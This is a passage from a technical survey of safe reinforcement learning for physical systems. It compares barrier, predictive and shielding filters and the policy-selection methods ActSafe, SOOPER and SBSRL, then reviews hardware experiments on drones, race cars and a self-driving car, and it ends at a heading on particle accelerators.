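Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combine a barrier filter with a Gaussian process that learns the error in a rough model. They use barrier functions of the form $h(s) = p^\top s + q$, where $s$ is the state, and require

$$p^\top\big(f(s) + g(s)u + \mu(s)\big) - k\,|p|^\top\sigma(s) + q \ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s) - \varepsilon.$$

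Here $f(s) + g(s)u$ is the rough model's prediction, $\mu(s)$ is the learned correction, and $k\,|p|^\top\sigma(s)$ allows for uncertainty in that correction. The slack $\varepsilon$ carries a huge penalty, so it rises above zero only when no available action meets the condition. If the filter never needs a slack above 0.01 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the system may leave the safe set, but $h$ stays above −0.1.

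The simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum, with a model that overstated its mass and length by 40%, and controlling the fourth car in a line of five. The filtered learners stayed within the limits throughout training, while almost every car-following trial without a filter had collisions. With $k = 2$, the 95% confidence again applies to each state separately, so the theorem is weaker than it looks. The proof also assumes that a valid safe set is given.

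If the model is very uncertain, the filter may be unable to certify any action. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) handles this without a backup controller. It assumes that a good enough action always exists and that the model is too uncertain to identify it. The learner tries the action with the highest upper bound on $\dot h$, measures the result, updates the model and checks again. If the action doesn't move the system away from danger, the measurement corrects the model's optimistic estimate.

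The limit on information gain ensures that the learner needs only a finite number of such readings, but it has to take them before the system reaches the boundary. For a confidence factor of 6, a total information gain of 10, a noise variance of 0.01, and a safety margin and Lipschitz constants of 1, the formula gives about 2,500 readings. If the state can change by 10 units per second, the learner has about a tenth of a second to take them all, or 0.04 milliseconds per reading. (The printed theorem has this inequality the wrong way round, requiring slower readings instead of faster ones.)

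Capone and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with readings every 0.01 milliseconds. The method could certify a car's actions without further exploration after about six seconds, and a quadrotor's after two. Both systems sometimes failed when readings were less frequent, though less often than with random exploratory actions. The quadrotor could also command a thrust acceleration of up to 15,000, more than a thousand times gravity in metric units, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on real drones.

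### Predictive filters: checking that a safe plan exists

A predictive filter doesn't need a map of all safe states. Like SafeMPC, it looks for a plan that ends in a region where a known controller is safe, called the terminal set, and falls back on its last certified plan if it finds no new one. Unlike SafeMPC, it accepts proposals from any learner. At each step it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2,$$

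subject to the constraints on the plan, and applies $u_0$. If the proposal begins a safe plan, it passes unchanged. To allow for model error, *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) surrounds the planned path with a widening tube, which does the same job as SafeMPC's ellipsoids.

The cart's terminal set can be all states in which the cart is stopped short of the wall. Suppose this filter acts every 0.1 seconds, while the reachability and barrier filters act continuously. The learner requests an acceleration of 2 m/s² when the cart is moving at 4 m/s. The table compares the accelerations the filters would command, with negative numbers for braking.

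| Distance to wall | Reachability | Barrier function, α = 1 | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 m | 2 | −3.5 | 2 |
| 3 m | 2 | −4.4 | 1.1 |
| 2.5 m | 2 | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| 2.29 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The reachability filter waits longest before overriding the learner, but it relies on continuous monitoring. If it checked only every 0.1 seconds, it would allow the cart to accelerate when it is at 2.5 m, and by the next check the cart could be 0.62 m too close to stop. In practice, the filter has to intervene somewhat before $V$ reaches zero.

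The predictive filter needs a plan long enough to reach the terminal set. In the worst case, five steps of full braking reduce the speed by only 1.75 m/s, so a filter that looks five steps ahead can't certify the cart at 4 m/s, however far away the wall is. Longer plans take more computation at every step, and for nonlinear dynamics the solver may miss its deadline or fail to find a plan even when one exists. *Physical AI* (2026) lists practical requirements for a filter, including a fallback for failed optimisation and sufficiently fresh state estimates. At 4 m/s, a position reading that is 0.05 seconds old is wrong by 0.2 m.

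Model predictive shielding avoids the optimisation. The computer simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed backup policy, and applies the backup if the simulated path isn't safe. Fixing the backup restricts the cart little, since full braking is its best backup anyway. A drone that could avoid an obstacle by swerving would be restricted more if its backup policy could only brake. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters of this kind by the set of states in which each leaves the learner's action unchanged.

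Small model errors can also leave a predictive filter without a solution. If the cart slips and ends up 2.2 m from the wall at 4 m/s, no certified plan exists, although its brakes may still stop it in time. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem that allows the limits to be violated and always has a solution. If the model is accurate, solving this problem guides the system back to states where the original filter works. This is a sensible way to recover, but it can't guarantee the cart avoids the wall.

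### Shields: enforcing rules about sequences of events

Some safety rules concern the order and timing of events, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. A computer translates the rule into an automaton, a finite list of situations with the permitted moves between them. If the controller acts once a second, the automaton only has to record whether the valve is closed or has been open for zero, one, two, or at least three seconds.

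The computer combines the automaton with a coarse, finite model of the machine and treats the result as a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the controller responds. It deletes the unsafe states, then keeps deleting any state from which the environment could force the game into a deleted one, until there are no more to delete. A controller that starts in one of the remaining states can follow the rule forever. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions before each choice or corrects the learner's choice afterwards, and it only needs to look up the answer while the learner is running.

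The finite model has to include everything the real machine might do, which can make a shield very cautious. Suppose the model divides the cart's track into half-metre cells and uses steps of 0.1 seconds. At 3 m/s, the cart moves 0.3 m in a step and may or may not enter the next cell. The model has to allow for a crossing at every step, as if the cart were moving at 5 m/s. Smaller cells reduce the error but increase the number of states. If the model omits a possible event, such as a sticking valve, the shield's proof doesn't cover it.

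### The learned safety layer

Dalal and colleagues' method looks much like a filter but requires less knowledge of the system. They collect data from random actions and train a small neural network $g$ to predict how an action changes a measured safety signal $c$ over one step:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top u.$$

The signal must stay at or below a limit $C$. If only one constraint matters at a time, the smallest correction has an exact formula:

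$$u^* = u - \lambda\,g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g(s)^\top u + c(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right).$$

Suppose a data centre is at 24°C with a limit of 25°C, and the learner wants to reduce the cooling by 4 units. Each unit of reduction raises the temperature by 0.5°C, so the predicted temperature is 26°C. This is 1°C over the limit, so $\lambda = 1/0.5^2 = 4$. The layer changes the reduction to $4 - 4 \times 0.5 = 2$ units, which gives exactly 25°C.

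In four simulated tasks, with 10 training runs each, Dalal and colleagues recorded no violations once the layer was in place. Penalising the learner for approaching the walls did not eliminate violations at any of the six penalty distances they tried. But they first collected data by taking random actions, and each of those episodes ran until it hit a limit or ran out of time. On a real machine, an operator would have to set a more conservative limit and have a backup ready to take over.

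The layer has no error bound and looks only one step ahead, so it can act too late even with a perfect model. If the cart is 0.5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, it could accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.1 seconds and still be 0.09 m away. The layer would allow this, but the cart would then crash even under full braking. The fitted model also leaves out motion that continues without an action, so it predicts that a coasting cart stays where it is. Dalal and colleagues restrict the method to systems where actions have fairly short-term effects, and leave a gap before the real limits. That may be reasonable for slow temperature changes, but choosing the gap requires the same knowledge of stopping distances that the other filters use explicitly.

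### What filters do to learning

A filter can prevent the learner from getting feedback on how bad its proposals are. At 2.5 m from the wall, the predictive filter turns proposed accelerations of 2, 0 and −3 m/s² into the same action, −3.1. All three earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't show that −3 was almost right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. Fisac and colleagues report a related effect in their first drone test, where frequent interventions slowed learning because the data did not show what the learner's own commands would have done.

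One remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. In the example, the penalty is 0.01 for a proposal of −3 and 26 for a proposal of 2, before weighting. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested this with a predictive filter on a small Crazyflie drone. A controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly when they added the filter afterwards. Such a controller may keep proposing actions that would break a limit while the filter keeps correcting them, which makes the motion jerky. A controller trained with the filter and the penalty flew more smoothly and accurately. However, it may depend on the filter and be unsafe without it.

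Cheng and colleagues instead add the filter's past corrections to the learner's policy, so the learner improves on the actions the system actually took. By the end of training on the pendulum, the filter no longer had to intervene.

Filtering doesn't have to lower the final performance. Oh and colleagues prove this for a perfect filter, which blocks only actions that could take the system out of the largest set of states that can be kept safe. This filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the learner can still use the best one. It also makes every other policy safe. The best performance with the filter therefore equals that of the best safe policy.

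They tested the idea on a simulated car, with five training runs for each of two tasks. With a filter that simulated the proposed action followed by a backup policy, the learner had no violations and performed at least as well as learners without a filter. With a filter based on a neural approximation of $V$, the learner had some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered learners.

The theorem does not apply to a filter that is too restrictive because its model is poor. Such a filter may block the best policy, and the learner then needs data to make the filter less restrictive. For the cart, reducing the possible model error from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s² would shorten the required distance at 4 m/s from 2.29 m to 1.78 m. The filter allows the cart to collect this data by braking hard 8 m from the wall or testing the floor near the wall at low speed. But a learner whose only objective is to reach its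 destination quickly has no reason to do either, and none of the filters would prompt it to.

An engineer can fix this by adding a rule that proposes informative actions, such as those with the most uncertain results, and letting the filter check them. This works only if the safe experiments provide the information the filter needs. If the brakes behave differently at high speed close to the wall, for instance because they are hot after a long run, slow tests near the wall and fast tests elsewhere may not reveal the difference. The filter must then keep its large margin, unless the engineer can justify an assumption linking those tests to the untested conditions.

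## Selecting whole policies with learned models

Several recent methods choose a complete policy for the next episode (one run of the system) instead of adding a separate rule for informative actions to a filter. Before the episode, the learner uses its model to predict how much reward a policy would earn, how much harm it might do and how much information it would provide. The policy can be a neural network with thousands of parameters, far too many for SafeOpt's grid. Most of the computing happens between episodes, whereas a predictive controller has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

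### A budget for every policy the learner runs

These methods use the constrained Markov decision process described earlier. An action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ leads to the next state

$$s_{t+1} = f^*(s_t, a_t) + w_t,$$

where $f^*$ is the unknown dynamics and $w_t$ is random noise. Every step earns a reward $r$ and incurs a cost $c$ of zero or more. If a policy $\pi$ runs for $T$ steps under dynamics $f$, its expected cost is

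$$J_c(\pi, f) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

and its expected reward $J_r(\pi, f)$ has the same form. The learner wants the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most a budget $d$. Because cost and reward are separate, a high reward can't make up for a crash. Safe exploration adds that the policy $\pi_n$ in every episode $n$, including the first, must satisfy $J_c(\pi_n, f^*) \le d$.

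Two of the methods below were tested on a small remote-controlled race car that has to reach a goal behind some tyres. The cost is the kinetic energy the car loses when it hits a tyre, so doubling the collision speed quadruples the cost. In one test the budget was 15, which allowed light contact.

The learner can't compute $J_c(\pi, f^*)$ because it doesn't know $f^*$. It does have a model with a prediction $\mu_n$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n$ for every state and action, and it treats any dynamics within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the prediction as plausible. If $\mathcal{F}_n$ is the set of plausible dynamics, a policy is certified when

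$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d.$$

The model is calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this set contains the true dynamics after every episode. Every certified policy then stays within the budget on the real system.

The theorems for all three methods below assume a known bound $B$ on the RKHS norm of each coordinate of the dynamics, which makes a Gaussian process model calibrated if the confidence factor is valid. They also assume independent, normally distributed noise and at least one starting policy that keeps to the budget. The starting policy is hard to check by testing. If a crash has a cost of 2,000 and happens in one run out of a hundred, the expected cost is 20, which is over the budget, but there is an 82% chance that twenty test runs include no crash.

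### Exploring, exploiting and expanding

An ordinary reinforcement learner must balance exploiting the best policy it knows against exploring policies that might be better. A safe learner must also enlarge its set of certified policies, because the best policy may not be certified at the start. These aims can conflict. The table shows an invented example for the race car, with a budget of 15. The last column is the sum of the model's standard deviations along the route.

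| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost under the plausible models | Uncertainty along the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide route | 10 | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Middle route | 13 to 15 | 4 to 12 | 3 |
| Wide route with hard braking | 6 to 7 | 2 to 13 | 8 |
| Tight route | 18 to 22 | 5 to 40 | 10 |

The tight route would earn the most reward, but under some plausible models its cost is far more than 15, so the learner can't certify it. Of the other three policies, the middle route has both the highest expected reward and the highest possible reward. A learner would therefore choose it whether it ranked policies by expected reward or explored by ranking them by possible reward. Neither learner would ever run the braking test, because it can't be the best policy. But the test would show how well the car can slow down, and the tight route's cost is so uncertain because the learner doesn't know this.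 If the results narrowed that cost to between 5 and 11, the learner could certify the tight route.

### ActSafe: gather information first

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) deals with the conflict by splitting learning into two stages. In the expansion stage, the learner ignores the reward and runs the certified policy with the most uncertainty along its route, which in the example is the braking test. After a fixed number of episodes, the learner switches to the certified policy with the best reward.

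The theoretical version expands its safe set much as SafeOpt does, with policies in place of settings. A new policy $\pi$ joins if some policy $\pi'$ already in the set satisfies

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d.$$

Here $P_n(\pi')$ is the highest cost of $\pi'$ under any plausible model, and $D(\pi, \pi')$ limits how much the costs of the two policies can differ. This limit is very loose. For example, if a 100-step episode has costs of at most 1 per step, Lipschitz constants of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives a limit of about 100 for two policies whose actions differ by 0.001 at every step. That is the most the episode can cost. The practical version therefore drops $D$ and checks each policy's worst-case cost directly, which is also safe if the model is calibrated.

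Besides the shared assumptions, the theorem requires Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the cost. It guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that every episode's policy stays within the budget. After enough episodes, the learner also finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one it could reach in a chosen number of expansion steps. The required number of episodes grows with at least the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

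As and colleagues tested a Gaussian process version of ActSafe on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. It never violated the safety constraints during ten exploration episodes. A version that planned with the model's mean prediction, ignoring its uncertainty, was unsafe. However, ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than the unsafe learners.

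For tasks with camera images, ActSafe replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. The networks start with random weights and can't yet predict danger, so the learner first collected data for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. After this warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than earlier methods, but it didn't eliminate violations. On a real machine, someone would have to supervise the warm-up or supply the data from elsewhere.

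Like StageOpt, ActSafe may spend its whole first stage on policies that perform poorly.

### SOOPER: explore until the budget is at risk

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), has no separate expansion stage. It starts an episode with the new policy and switches to a known conservative policy if the budget is at risk, so it doesn't have to certify the new policy for the whole episode. In the example, it could start on the tight route straight away, with the wide-route policy as its backup.

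Before each action, the learner adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost. The estimate assumes that the car takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy, and it includes a penalty for model uncertainty at every predicted step. If the total is below the budget, the car takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over, and the safety proof assumes that it stays in control until the end of the episode.

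The next table shows one drive on the tight route, again with invented numbers and a budget of 15. For simplicity, it leaves out discounting, which makes later costs count slightly less.

| Moment | Cost so far | Predicted further cost | Charge for uncertainty | Total | Policy in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | New policy |
| First bend | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 | New policy |
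| After brushing a tyre | 5 | 3 | 9 | 17 | Backup policy |

The backup policy takes over at a total of 17, although the car has used only a third of its budget. The data from the drive then improve the model. If the penalty for uncertainty falls from 9 to 3 in a later episode, the total after the same contact is 11, and the new policy can continue.

The proof resembles the one for SafeMPC. When the learner approves an action, it has already included the cost of switching to the backup policy afterwards. If it can't approve the next action, it can still switch and keep the expected cost of the episode within the budget. This guarantee holds only on average over the random noise. A violent collision with a cost of 40 would put the episode over budget immediately, and no backup policy could undo it. The check only ensures that such collisions are rare enough to keep the average at or below 15.

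The learner trains its next policy inside the learned model, where reckless driving does no damage. Whenever the backup policy would take over, the simulated run ends, and the learner receives a low estimate of what the backup policy would have earned from there. Suppose a run earns 8 before the switch and the backup policy would earn at least 4 more. The run counts as 12, so a route that earns 14 without a switch is better. This gives the learner feedback that an ordinary filter can hide. In simulated tests without these early endings, the learner kept incurring high costs, partly because it got no feedback on when its proposals would trigger the backup policy.

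SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward to encourage both exploration and expansion. The learner can use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm because the simulated task no longer has a separate constraint.

SOOPER's safety theorem adds known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the reward and the cost to the shared assumptions. It also requires the backup policy to keep to the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost is then within the budget in every episode. A second theorem limits the total reward the learner gives up during $N$ episodes, compared with the best safe policy, to roughly

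$$\gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where $\gamma$ is the maximum information gain from the data. ActSafe has no comparable limit, because its guarantee covers only the policy it finds at the end.

For the average loss per episode to shrink to zero, $\gamma$ must grow more slowly than the seventh root of $N$. The squared exponential kernel satisfies this condition. A Matérn kernel, given the growth rate stated earlier, satisfies it only if the smoothness parameter $\nu$ is more than three times the number of inputs. The race car has seven state variables and two controls, so $\nu$ would have to exceed 27, compared with 2.5 in the earlier example.

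A good backup policy also speeds up learning. In one simulated test, Wendl and colleagues reduced the goal's size from 0.3 to 0.15 and gave SOOPER a policy trained on the larger goal. A second learner, which started from the same policy but used a hand-written braking rule as its backup, stayed safe and learned more slowly than SOOPER. Two learners that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes.

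Engineers can train a conservative backup policy in simulation, but ordinary methods may not make it conservative enough. A common approach, domain randomisation, varies the simulator's physical properties during training so that the policy can handle a range of conditions. In *SPiDR* (2025), policies trained this way greatly exceeded their safety limits on a real race car and a four-legged robot. SPiDR adds a penalty wherever the varied simulations predict different next states, and its policies stayed within the limits on both machines. Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR to train the backup policies for their simulated tests.

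### SBSRL: test each policy on many models

The worst-case cost in the certification test is hard to compute because the set of plausible dynamics is infinite. ActSafe and SOOPER replace it with penalties for uncertainty, which can be too cautious. Vignola and colleagues' method, sampling-based safe reinforcement learning (SBSRL), instead uses the random draws described earlier.

SBSRL chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward, subject to two conditions:

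$$J_c(\pi, f_n^m) \le d - \Delta \ \text{ for every sampled model } f_n^m, \qquad E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|\sigma_n(s_t, a_t)\|\right] \ge d_\sigma.$$

The margin $\Delta$ allows for the difference between the true dynamics and the closest sample. The second condition requires a minimum uncertainty along the route, so that each episode provides useful data. After every episode, the learner clips the sampled models to the new error bounds, which makes the safety test less restrictive.

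In the race car example, if the minimum $d_\sigma$ is 2, SBSRL runs the middle route, which has an uncertainty of 3 and the highest reward of the certified policies. If the minimum is 5, only the braking test qualifies. SBSRL therefore gives up reward for information only when the certified policy with the highest reward has an uncertainty below the minimum. When no certified policy reaches the minimum, exploration ends, and the learner runs the certified policy with the highest reward.

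The safety guarantee holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$ and requires a starting policy that meets its budget with a margin under every initially plausible model. If the kernel is also smooth and the information gain grows slowly, a further theorem guarantees that exploration ends after finitely many episodes. The final policy's reward is then nearly as high as that of the best policy that meets the budget with a margin and that the learner can reach through a continuous series of safe policies.

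The formula for the minimum $d_\sigma$ contains quantities that are hard to estimate, so Vignola and colleagues tune it by hand. This is less risky than tuning a confidence factor because, in theory, a poor choice wastes episodes or ends exploration too early, but the safety condition still applies.

In simulations with Gaussian processes, SBSRL stayed within the budget on the two swing-up tasks used to test ActSafe. A version that checked only the mean prediction exceeded the budget on both. On the pendulum, SBSRL also found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

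Vignola and colleagues also compared a neural network version of SBSRL with SOOPER on five simulated tasks. They trained five starting models per task and ran each with five random seeds. SBSRL stayed within the budget throughout and, by their account, collected more reward than the other safe methods. The three methods come from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich, so tests by an independent group would be valuable.

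### The race car experiments

The race car is a demanding test because it moves fast and receives 60 commands per second. The motors and the motion-capture cameras that track the car add delays.

Wendl and colleagues started SOOPER with a policy trained in a physics simulator, then let it learn on the real car. They ran this experiment with five random seeds. By the end of training, SOOPER earned roughly twice the starting policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. They then repeated the experiment with a starting policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps (roughly ten minutes of driving) rather than in the simulator. SOOPER again improved on the starting policy and satisfied the constraint.

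Vignola and colleagues used the same kind of car and task for SBSRL. They first collected 25,000 steps of real driving with a safe but slow policy and trained the models on them. The learner then drove 75 episodes with each of three random seeds. To compensate for the delays, it received the last five states and commands as input. These total 45 numbers, a large number for a Gaussian process.

They compared SBSRL with an otherwise identical learner that applied the budget only to the average of the networks' cost estimates. Both started with the same data and models. SBSRL improved on the starting policy's reward and stayed within the budget, while the other learner incurred higher costs. This suggests that checking each network separately prevented some collisions, but three seeds are too few to estimate the benefit precisely.

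### What the theorems do not cover

On the car, both teams replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, so neither safety theorem covers those runs.

SBSRL's proof also requires far more models than the experiments used. The minimum of 13,700 samples in the earlier example applies only if the samples don't have to match the true dynamics closely. But the margin $\Delta$ grows with the square of the episode's length. With 100 steps, costs of at most 1 per step and noise of 0.1, keeping $\Delta$ below 1 in that example requires a sample within 0.000005 of the true dynamics everywhere. Even if a random function had a 1% chance of staying that close to zero in each coordinate, a very generous assumption, the formula would require more than a trillion samples.

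The Gaussian process simulations used 30 samples, and the car used five networks. If the true dynamics were like another random draw from the same source as the five networks, they would have a one-in-six chance of producing a higher cost than all five. The networks' results on simulated tasks were more encouraging. On the cart and pole, five networks were enough to stay safe, and larger ensembles increased the safety margin but slightly reduced the reward.

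SBSRL's theorem does not cover even its main Gaussian process results. To save computing time, the researchers drew a new random outcome at every simulated step instead of following one sampled model throughout. They also enforced the budget with a fixed penalty, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. In a separate comparison, the version that matches the theory also had no violations.

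SOOPER's penalty for uncertainty has a similar problem. In the proof, the penalty is the model's standard deviation times a factor that depends on the noise, the discount and the number of state variables. With seven state variables, a confidence factor of 6, noise of 0.1, a discount of 0.99 and costs of at most 1, this multiplier is about 21,700. A standard deviation of 0.001 at a single step would then add about 22 to the predicted cost, enough to trigger the backup policy under a budget of 15. In practice, a designer would choose a smaller multiplier. Wendl and colleagues varied it in simulation and found that larger values kept the cost within the budget more consistently but reduced performance.

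The evidence that the car was safe therefore comes mainly from the experiments, in which SBSRL drove 225 episodes across three seeds. Even if every episode had stayed within the budget, and each had the same independent chance of failure, the data could rule out only failure rates above about 1.3% with 95% confidence. That is good enough for a small car among tyres, but not for a machine that could injure someone.

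### Why an average budget permits single accidents

Even if an engineer had a calibrated model and enough samples, the theorems would limit only the expected cost of each episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget.

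The theorems' high-probability guarantees cover only the expected cost, so they don't rule out such accidents. Both car teams also plotted the mean cost across seeds, which can hide an individual collision. If three runs have costs of 0, 0 and 40, the mean is 13.3, and the plot would show no violation of a budget of 15.

An engineer can make accidents rarer by giving them a high cost, but the budget applies to each episode separately. With a budget of 15, a damaging crash would need a cost of at least 112,500 to keep the probability of any such crash in 75 episodes below 1%. The learner's cost predictions would then depend almost entirely on a rare event it has never observed.

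Some newer methods replace or supplement the average. *SteinGate* (2026) applies a function to each episode's total cost before averaging, so that high-cost episodes can count for more. For instance, if the function counted only the part of the cost above 25, the policy with ten bad episodes in a hundred would score 7.5, and a limit of 1 would exclude it.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the remaining budget into a limit on the cost of each action. In the simplest case, a remaining budget of 12 with 60 steps to go would allow 0.2 per step. This prevents a learner from using the whole budget on one dangerous action, but only if the learner can predict the action's cost before taking it. Like the learned safety layer, a limit on immediate cost can act too late.

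Murali et al. argue that zero violations in expectation is not enough when a single violation can cause damage. Their guarantee covers every step, but only on a finite map with known moves. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both name safety in individual states as future work. Until learned neural network policies have a guarantee that covers every step, an engineer who can't accept a single crash needs a separate safeguard, such as a filter with a justified braking distance.

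## Results on robots, industrial plants and patients

The learner chose whole neural network policies for a physical machine in the race car studies of SOOPER and SBSRL. In most other hardware experiments, it only tuned a few settings of an ordinary controller, using SafeOpt or one of its relatives, and each trial was a short run of the machine. Most of these experiments used a guessed confidence factor, so the evidence for their safety has to come from the trials.

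### How common safe methods are

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, in which Bayesian optimisation chose settings on real hardware. Of these, 57 used the basic method with no extensions. In another 10, the learner learned a constraint but was allowed to violate it during tuning, and 16 used safe exploration. Cross-referencing the review's lists of methods and applications shows which applications those 16 studies covered.

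| Field | Hardware studies | Studies with safe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, crawling and hopping robots | 28 | 2 |
| Laboratory demonstrators | 26 | 6 |
| Robot manipulation | 17 | 1 |
| Medical | 17 | 0 |
| Industrial and process control | 11 | 5 |
| Cars | 5 | 1 |
| Other | 8 | 1 |

Two studies are each counted in two rows, so the middle column adds up to 112. Safe methods are most common in industry, where a failure can stop production, and rare on walking robots, which someone can usually pick up after a fall. The medical row doesn't fit this pattern.

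Three of the 16 safe studies date from 2025 and concern precision motion systems for the semiconductor industry, miniature race cars and an electric motor. None of the 16 concerns cooling, the subject of the simulated data centre experiments described earlier. The review includes a wind farm experiment, but that team used a local search instead of safe exploration. Stenger and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete, and it omits two of the experiments described below.

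Stenger and colleagues also describe how teams set up the safe methods. The confidence factor is usually 2 or 3. The most common kernel is a fairly rough Matérn kernel ($\nu = 1.5$) with a short length-scale, which is cautious because each reading can then show only nearby settings to be safe. Many teams also keep the kernel fixed throughout the run, as Schillinger and colleagues (2017) did for engine measurements and Widmer and colleagues (2023) did for a legged robot, where the learner tuned a model predictive controller and computed a separate safe set for each operating condition. Refitting the kernel during tuning led to violations in two earlier studies, and fixing it avoids this cause of failure. But teams still have to choose the fixed values, and Stenger and colleagues concede that it isn't always clear how to do this for a truly unknown function.

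### A quadrotor and a race car with the same recipe

Berkenkamp and colleagues were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot, a small commercial quadrotor, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The learner tuned the position and velocity gains of the controller for one horizontal direction. Separate controllers handled the other directions and the heading. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways, while overhead cameras tracked it. The score combined tracking error with control effort.

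The candidates were 10,000 pairs of gains, deliberately including some that were certain to crash the drone. The starting pair was stable but performed poorly. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have begun with the pair whose performance was most uncertain, which was unstable. SafeOpt's first three trials were close to the starting pair. Its later trials spread out across the safe region and then concentrated on the best part of it.

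The safety constraint was a minimum score, set relative to the starting controller's. The minimum has to be a little below the starting score, because otherwise the learner can't certify any neighbouring settings. (Taken literally, the printed formula requires a cost 5% below the starting controller's, so the starting controller itself would fail.) With a confidence factor of 2, none of the 30 trials fell below the minimum. The team gives no percentage for the improvement, only a plot of flight paths in which the best controller moves faster and more smoothly. They don't describe a net, a safety pilot or an automatic cut-off.

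Wischnewski, Betz and Lohmann (2019) used much the same method to bring an autonomous race car close to its handling limit. They tuned one setting, again with a confidence factor of 2 and a fixed, rough kernel with a short length-scale. This time some trials violated the safety constraint, which Stenger and colleagues attribute to wrongly chosen kernel settings.

One plausible explanation is that tyres lose grip quickly once they start to slide. The safety margin may then change slowly in gentle driving but drop steeply near the limit of grip, so a length-scale that suits gentle driving is too long near the limit. The same procedure had worked on a drone with two gains but failed on a car with one, so the number of settings is a poor guide to how risky a tuning task is.

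### Steering a car with Lipschitz constants

In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) describe the first hardware test of a method based on LoSBO, which certifies settings as safe using only a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit. They extended LoSBO to handle several constraints and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra on a closed test track. Each trial was one lap, at about 55 km/h on the straights and more slowly in the bends.

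Under the first of two constraints, the car had to stay within 2 m of its planned path so that it wouldn't leave the track. The second was meant to catch controllers that follow the bends well but oscillate on a straight. Towards the end of each lap, the computer gave the controller a false reading that put the car 1 m off its path, as if a gust of wind had pushed it. While the controller corrected this error, the car had to turn no faster than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second.

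Stopping after every lap to wait for the next setting would have been impractical, so the learner chose the next setting while the car was still testing the current one. It used only completed laps to decide what was safe.

In the first experiment, the learner tuned one setting in 15 trials and improved the score by 70%. In the second, it started from a reasonable result of the first, tuned all three settings in 13 trials, and improved the score by another 28%. Neither experiment violated a constraint. The confidence factor doesn't affect safety in this method, and Menn and colleagues don't give its value. A copilot on board could follow the learner's plots during the drive.

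The certificate depends on the Lipschitz constants, which came from expert judgement and simulation. With each setting scaled to run from 0 to 1, the constant for the turning rate was 3 in simulation and 1.5 on the real car. The team doesn't explain why the real car needed only half the simulated value, and the choice matters. Suppose the car doesn't turn at all in response to the imaginary gust, the best possible reading. With the noise limit of 0.1 given in their table, the reading then certifies settings up to

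$$\frac{0.2 - 0.1}{1.5} = 0.067$$

away, or about 7% of the range. With a constant of 3, it would certify only about 3%. The smaller constant let the learner take larger steps, and with only 15 trials it may have been necessary for making progress. But if the simulated value was the right one, part of what the learner certified on the real car was not actually proven safe.

A fault in the communication protocol also sent the learner some false readings. The team found the correct values in the log files afterwards. The car stayed safe despite the fault, which the team regards as a sign that the method is robust. But the proof requires every reading to be within the noise limit, so it doesn't apply here.

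The experiment also doesn't show that the Lipschitz method is safer than the alternatives. In simulation, the team ran each method 100 times from the same starting controller, and neither the Lipschitz method nor SafeOpt had any violations. The argument for the Lipschitz method is still that its assumptions are easier for an engineer to judge.

### Particle accelerators

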